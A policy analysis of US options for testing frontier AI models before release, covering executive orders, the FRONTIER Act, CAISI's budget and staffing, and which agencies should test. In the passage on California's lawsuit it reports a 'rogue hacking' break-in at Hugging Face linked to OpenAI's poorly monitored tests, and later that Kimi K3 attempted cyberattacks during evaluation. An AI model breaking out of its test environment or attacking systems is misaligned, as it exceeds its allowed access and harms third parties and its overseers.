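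Congress has also rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which senators voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If a president later claimed to preempt those laws by order, challengers could cite the vote to argue that the order fell in Jackson's third category. The argument isn't conclusive, since dropping a clause from a bill doesn't enact its opposite, but the vote gives the president no support.

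### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance by failing to secure and monitor its tests, and of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta described the break-in as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

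The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct at issue. Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include better monitoring and secure testing environments, and that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation.

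California has not proved its allegations, and a judge may hesitate to treat a laboratory's internal tests as a public nuisance. But the two claims rest on general state law, so the federal government could not end the case by defeating California's AI statutes. If Bonta wins, a state court could set binding conditions on how OpenAI tests its models, something no federal agency has done. The conditions would apply only to OpenAI, though other developers would have reason to copy them.

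### How long an order would last

A testing requirement that rested only on an executive order could disappear as quickly as EO 14110, which lasted less than fifteen months, so a developer with a risky model might wait for the next election.

A final agency rule is harder to remove. The agency normally has to propose the repeal, consider comments and give reasons that a court will accept, which often takes a year or more. In 1983, the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags because the agency had not adequately explained the repeal.

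But a rule has little effect if officials won't enforce it. Trump's officials left Biden's AI Diffusion Rule in place for most of two years without enforcing it. Rules also take time to finish, and Biden's term ended before the Commerce Department completed its rule on developer reports. Congress can cancel a recently finished rule by a simple majority in each house if the president agrees, so a rule completed in the last months of a term is especially vulnerable.

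Lawsuits could end an order sooner, though perhaps not immediately. According to the Congressional Research Service, lower courts ruled against Trump's tariffs but paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled. The broadest tariffs had by then lasted more than ten months. A testing order might last about as long even if the president eventually lost. Officials would learn something about the models released in those months, but developers who had fought the order in court might be less willing to volunteer for testing afterwards.

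### Whether to wait for Congress

The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers would have to publish their safety procedures, follow them and hire an independent auditor every year. Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess the biggest developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

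The bill therefore relies mainly on private assessors and does not make every release wait for a federal test. But according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", including one used only inside the company. IEEPA does not clearly grant this power. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

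The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trahan is already rewriting it. The first version would have barred states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Her November outline would let stronger state laws stand, but Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, wants one national standard because different state rules are costly, especially for small companies. Fiefia objects to freezing state laws even for three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

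Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To enact a bill, they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. If every member voted, an override would take at least 11 more senators and up to 31 more representatives. A bill therefore probably needs support from Republicans or Trump.

Besides legal certainty, another reason to wait for Congress is that it could require officials to disclose their decisions, give developers access to the courts and limit how long a restriction lasts. The Center for American Progress wants all of these safeguards because it fears that a president could use control over releases to help allies. It imagines officials secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing the other. An executive order could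 also promise fair treatment, but the president who signed it could change it.

One argument for acting now is that a dangerous model may appear before Congress passes a law. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that officials need to prepare in any case, because neither the government nor outside testers could yet handle reviews on a large scale. If Congress required tests tomorrow, models might at first have to wait for review. They also warn that unprepared officials are more likely to overreact in a crisis.

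Ball and Frazier propose a voluntary period of two or three weeks in which CAISI tests a model and warns CISA about serious dangers. CISA could then use existing emergency powers and funds to help local governments and companies prepare. They expect laboratories to agree because none wants to be blamed for a wave of attacks after skipping a federal test. That is plausible for the largest companies, which already cooperate, but much less so for a smaller developer that needs a successful launch to survive, or one that intends to publish its weights and have no further role in how the model is used.

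Only a binding rule could make an unwilling developer submit to testing, and the president probably cannot impose one on domestic releases without Congress. He can set up a voluntary testing system now and ask Congress for a narrow power to delay a release. If a model poses an immediate foreign threat, he could still try to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) or export controls, with a written finding prepared in case of a court challenge.

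## Staff, money and the agency in charge

Voluntary testing requires money for testers, even though it can proceed without a new statute. Congress gave CAISI at most $10 million for 2026, and Trump added no funding in EO 14409.

### What an agency can do when an order brings no money

If Trump ordered CAISI to test every major model for biological risk without providing funds, CAISI could probably pay for the work from NIST's research account.

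The Antideficiency Act bars federal officials, including CAISI's, from spending or promising more than Congress has appropriated, or committing money before Congress provides it. Officials who break this law can lose their jobs, and a wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The Act also restricts unpaid help, though NIST can host guest researchers under written agreements, an option listed in its *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

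CAISI would therefore have to take money or people from other work:

| Route | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reprogramming | Moving money between projects in one account | Commerce usually has to notify the appropriations committees 15 days before a large shift |
| Transfer | Moving money between accounts | Needs a statute; Commerce's yearly spending act usually allows up to 5% of an account |
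| Economy Act of 1932 | Paying another agency to do the work | The paying agency needs money that it could lawfully spend on that work itself |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Borrowing staff from universities, some nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Normally two years, with one extension; excludes ordinary companies |
| Detail | Borrowing an employee from another agency | The borrower normally repays the salary, unless the work also serves the lender |

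The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, thinks reprogramming could supply a meaningful share of what CAISI needs. It estimates that NIST's research account is about $1.1 billion and that roughly 70% of it is flexible. The flexible amount may be smaller in practice. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), by two NIST officials, lists $844 million for the laboratories in 2026 and $405 million for projects that Congress chose. Raising CAISI's budget to the $84 million a year that IFP recommends would take about 9% of the laboratories' funding. The administration already wants to cut the laboratories' funding by 14% in 2027, and the House's draft would cut it slightly more.

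The lack of a full-year budget is another obstacle. Congress had passed none of its regular 2027 spending bills when the financial year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). Agencies are operating under a stopgap law until 11 December. Such laws generally keep spending near the previous year's level and prevent agencies from starting new programmes. If this one expires without a replacement, the Antideficiency Act will stop most unfunded work that doesn't protect life or property. CAISI might then have to send its testers home in the middle of a review.

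### CAISI's budget

The Commerce Department created CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it a greater focus on national security. Its workload has grown since then. In May 2026, it made testing agreements with three more developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach.

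Congress's 2026 spending agreement set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, including "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for agencies' computing projects. IFP therefore puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million.

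Comparisons with British funding differ because of the loan. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

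Another loan from the Technology Modernization Fund would be a poor substitute for an appropriation, because CAISI has no obvious income to repay it with. Since May 2025, the fund has prioritised full repayment of new investments, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026).

For 2027, NIST asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI, an $11 million base plus a $16 million increase. (Gates and Szakal's slides give $28 million.) The request is close to the $26 million that IFP estimates a limited centre would need to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. The administration prepared the request before Anthropic released the Mythos preview in April.

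A House bill would put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The science committee approved it unanimously in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and offered and then withdrew an amendment for $100 million. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on hiring technical experts, because nobody yet knew the right number. Either amount would only be an authorisation, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending act.

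### A vacant post and halted reports

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI. The White House removed him four days later, partly, it seems, because of its hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, took over as acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent head as of an Associated Press report on 8 November.

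In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented EO 14409, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The pause was partial. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. In July, CAISI and the British institute published early findings on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks during their tests. Officials may have applied the pause mainly to American models. But Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that even the reports on Chinese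 models no longer covered propaganda and censorship (Khanna (2026)).

The pause also weakens CAISI's case for more money, because NIST measures the value of the 2027 funding increase by the number of reports published on frontier models. It projects eight reports that year with the increase and four without it.

### Whether CAISI should answer to the White House

In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

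A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making AI decisions. Supporters also think the move could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models supports their argument if Transformer's account is right. CAISI had apparently tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer reported that its evaluations seemed to have little influence on the outcome. That would mean CAISI did its work but had no one to press its findings on the president. Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress instead that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation.

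Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy over consumer protection and civil rights. The removal of Burns and the pause in reports give these critics good reason to worry.

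CAISI could have the president's attention without giving his staff control over its findings. Trump could order CAISI to send each result to the White House and the Commerce Department at the same time, forbid officials in either place to change the result, and require a short unclassified summary once the model is on sale. He could revoke the order, but he would have to do it openly. An informal arrangement may leave no record of who asked for a change, and it depends heavily on individuals such as Cairncross, who lost his post within weeks of the report.

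### CISA's losses and the hiring programmes

CISA has far more money than CAISI, but Horizon reports that it lost about a third of its staff in the year to June 2026. By then it had no Senate-confirmed director and was on its third acting one. Trump nevertheless gave it new duties in EO 14409.

Senate appropriators' 12 November draft for 2027 proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA, about $77 million more than in 2026. MeriTalk reported that the draft included more than $60 million to hire people for critical positions. If pay and benefits come to $200,000 a person, that would cover about 300 hires. CISA had roughly 3,400 employees before the cuts, and 300 hires would replace less than a third of those who left.

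In June, Trump ordered two measures to give agencies more expert help. In EO 14409, he told the Office of Personnel Management to recruit more cybersecurity specialists through Tech Force, a programme begun in 2025 that places technologists in agencies for limited terms. In NSPM-11, he told the same office to create an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of vetted outside experts whom agencies can call on. Vetting experts in advance could save months in an emergency, but the reserve doesn't add to an agency's daily capacity.

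These programmes seem not to have solved CISA's shortage by November. Besides the Senate's proposal, a bill introduced by Representative Vince Fong would create a CISA pilot to bring in AI specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

The hiring process is part of the difficulty. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, blames rigid rankings of candidates and job protections that make managers reluctant to hire. Those rules exist partly to prevent favouritism, and faster hiring would not have helped Burns, who lost his job for reasons unrelated to his ability. Pay is also a problem. NIST budgeted $143,913 or $169,279 a year for each scientist it wants to add to CAISI, while leading AI companies pay senior researchers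 several times as much.

### Three homes for model testing

CAISI, the NSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories could each take charge of testing:

| | CAISI | NSA | National laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory footing | No statute of its own; relies on NIST's general powers over AI standards and measurement | Statutes for intelligence and network defence; its role in judging commercial models comes from EO 14409 | Statutes for nuclear security and AI research; neither June directive puts them in charge of testing commercial models |
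| Skills | Evaluating frontier models and working with their developers | Hacking and network defence | Biology, chemistry, nuclear weapons and supercomputing |
| Secure facilities | Leads unclassified evaluations | Extensive | Classified sites at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia |
| Openness | Published reports until the June pause, and a few since | Secret benchmark and threshold | Publish much of their science but not their weapons work |
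| Independence | Commerce promotes American industry, and the White House has intervened | Part of the Pentagon; also breaks into foreign systems | Contractors run nearly all of them for the department, which has computing agreements with AI companies |

The NSA is the obvious choice for hacking tests because it knows how foreign intelligence services work and can keep the test questions secret. OpenAI and others have argued that a civilian agency should evaluate models. A civilian agency can explain its results more freely, although developers may simply prefer a tester with less power over them.

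The laboratories are the best place for biological tests that involve classified information. Their contractors can also pay more than the federal salary scale allows. Kratsios suggested in mid-2025 that the Energy Department could take on evaluations of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

CAISI is best placed to test how models behave, which depends more on long experience with the models than on secret intelligence. Transformer reported in July that many people considered CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. The staff included Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment work at OpenAI. The Associated Press has since reported staff departures.

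Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State departments, and the House bill would commission a study of moving it out of NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded laboratory under Commerce that could recruit as competitively as industry does. Such a laboratory could ease the pay problem, but it would take time to set up, and the government would have to keep testing new models in the meantime.

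The agencies can divide the work now. CAISI already leads a task force of experts from the NSA and from departments including Energy and Homeland Security, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Trump could amend section 3 of EO 14409 to give hacking tests to the NSA, biological tests to the laboratories and behavioural tests to CAISI. CAISI could also be the developers' single point of contact, so a company would not have to negotiate three sets of terms.

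### How many testers the government needs

The number of testers depends on how many models come out and how thoroughly the government examines them. A rough estimate for reviewing every major release within 30 days can start from these assumptions:

- Six developers each release a major model every three months, making 24 a year.
- A review takes 21 working days, or about 30 calendar days.
- It occupies 16 technical employees: six on hacking, four on biology and six on behaviour.
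- Each tester spends 110 working days a year on reviews and about as many on building new tests.
- There is one support employee for every eight testers.
- Each employee costs $350,000 a year, IFP's estimate for pay and related costs. IFP's allowances for other overheads, contractors and computing raise this to about $454,000.

The reviews would take 24 × 16 × 21 = 8,064 working days a year. At 110 days per tester, that requires about 73 testers. With nine support staff, the total is 82 people and about $37 million a year.

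About two reviews would be under way on an average day. If developers chose their dates independently, more than four would overlap about 5% of the time. Four simultaneous reviews would occupy 64 of the 73 testers and largely stop work on new tests. Competitors often release models close together, so the actual peaks would probably be higher.

At the same cost per person, CAISI's $10 million pays for about 22 people, roughly a quarter of the total. The $27 million request would pay for about 59. Not all of them could test new American models, because CAISI also assesses Chinese models and helps write guidelines. NIST's list of 34 new posts includes two for specialists in offensive hacking and none with the title of biologist, though some of the research scientists might be biologists.

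Dividing the work would make CAISI's share more affordable:

| Tests that CAISI runs itself | Staff at CAISI | Cost to CAISI per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, biology and behaviour | 82 | $37 million |
| Biology and behaviour | 52 | $24 million |
| Behaviour only | 31 | $14 million |

The other agencies would need people for the rest. The NSA does not say how many testers it can spare. The Energy Department could fairly easily pay for four biology testers per review, since the Senate's 2027 draft would give it $54.2 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*.

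The size of the team is the least certain assumption, and doubling it would double the cost. Computing could also cost more. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in free computing credits. At that rate, 24 reviews would need $9.6 million in computing, about $7 million more than estimated. Developers could donate the computing power, but the government would then depend on the companies it was testing.

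Even so, the amounts are small by federal standards. The administration has requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure as part of a separate defence package, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The $37 million is less than a thousandth of that request, which Congress has not approved.

More money would take time to increase testing. NIST expects its 34 new posts to provide only 25 person-years of work in their first year because some will still be vacant. A staff shortage could still limit testing if reviews were compulsory. Under Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, but the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline.
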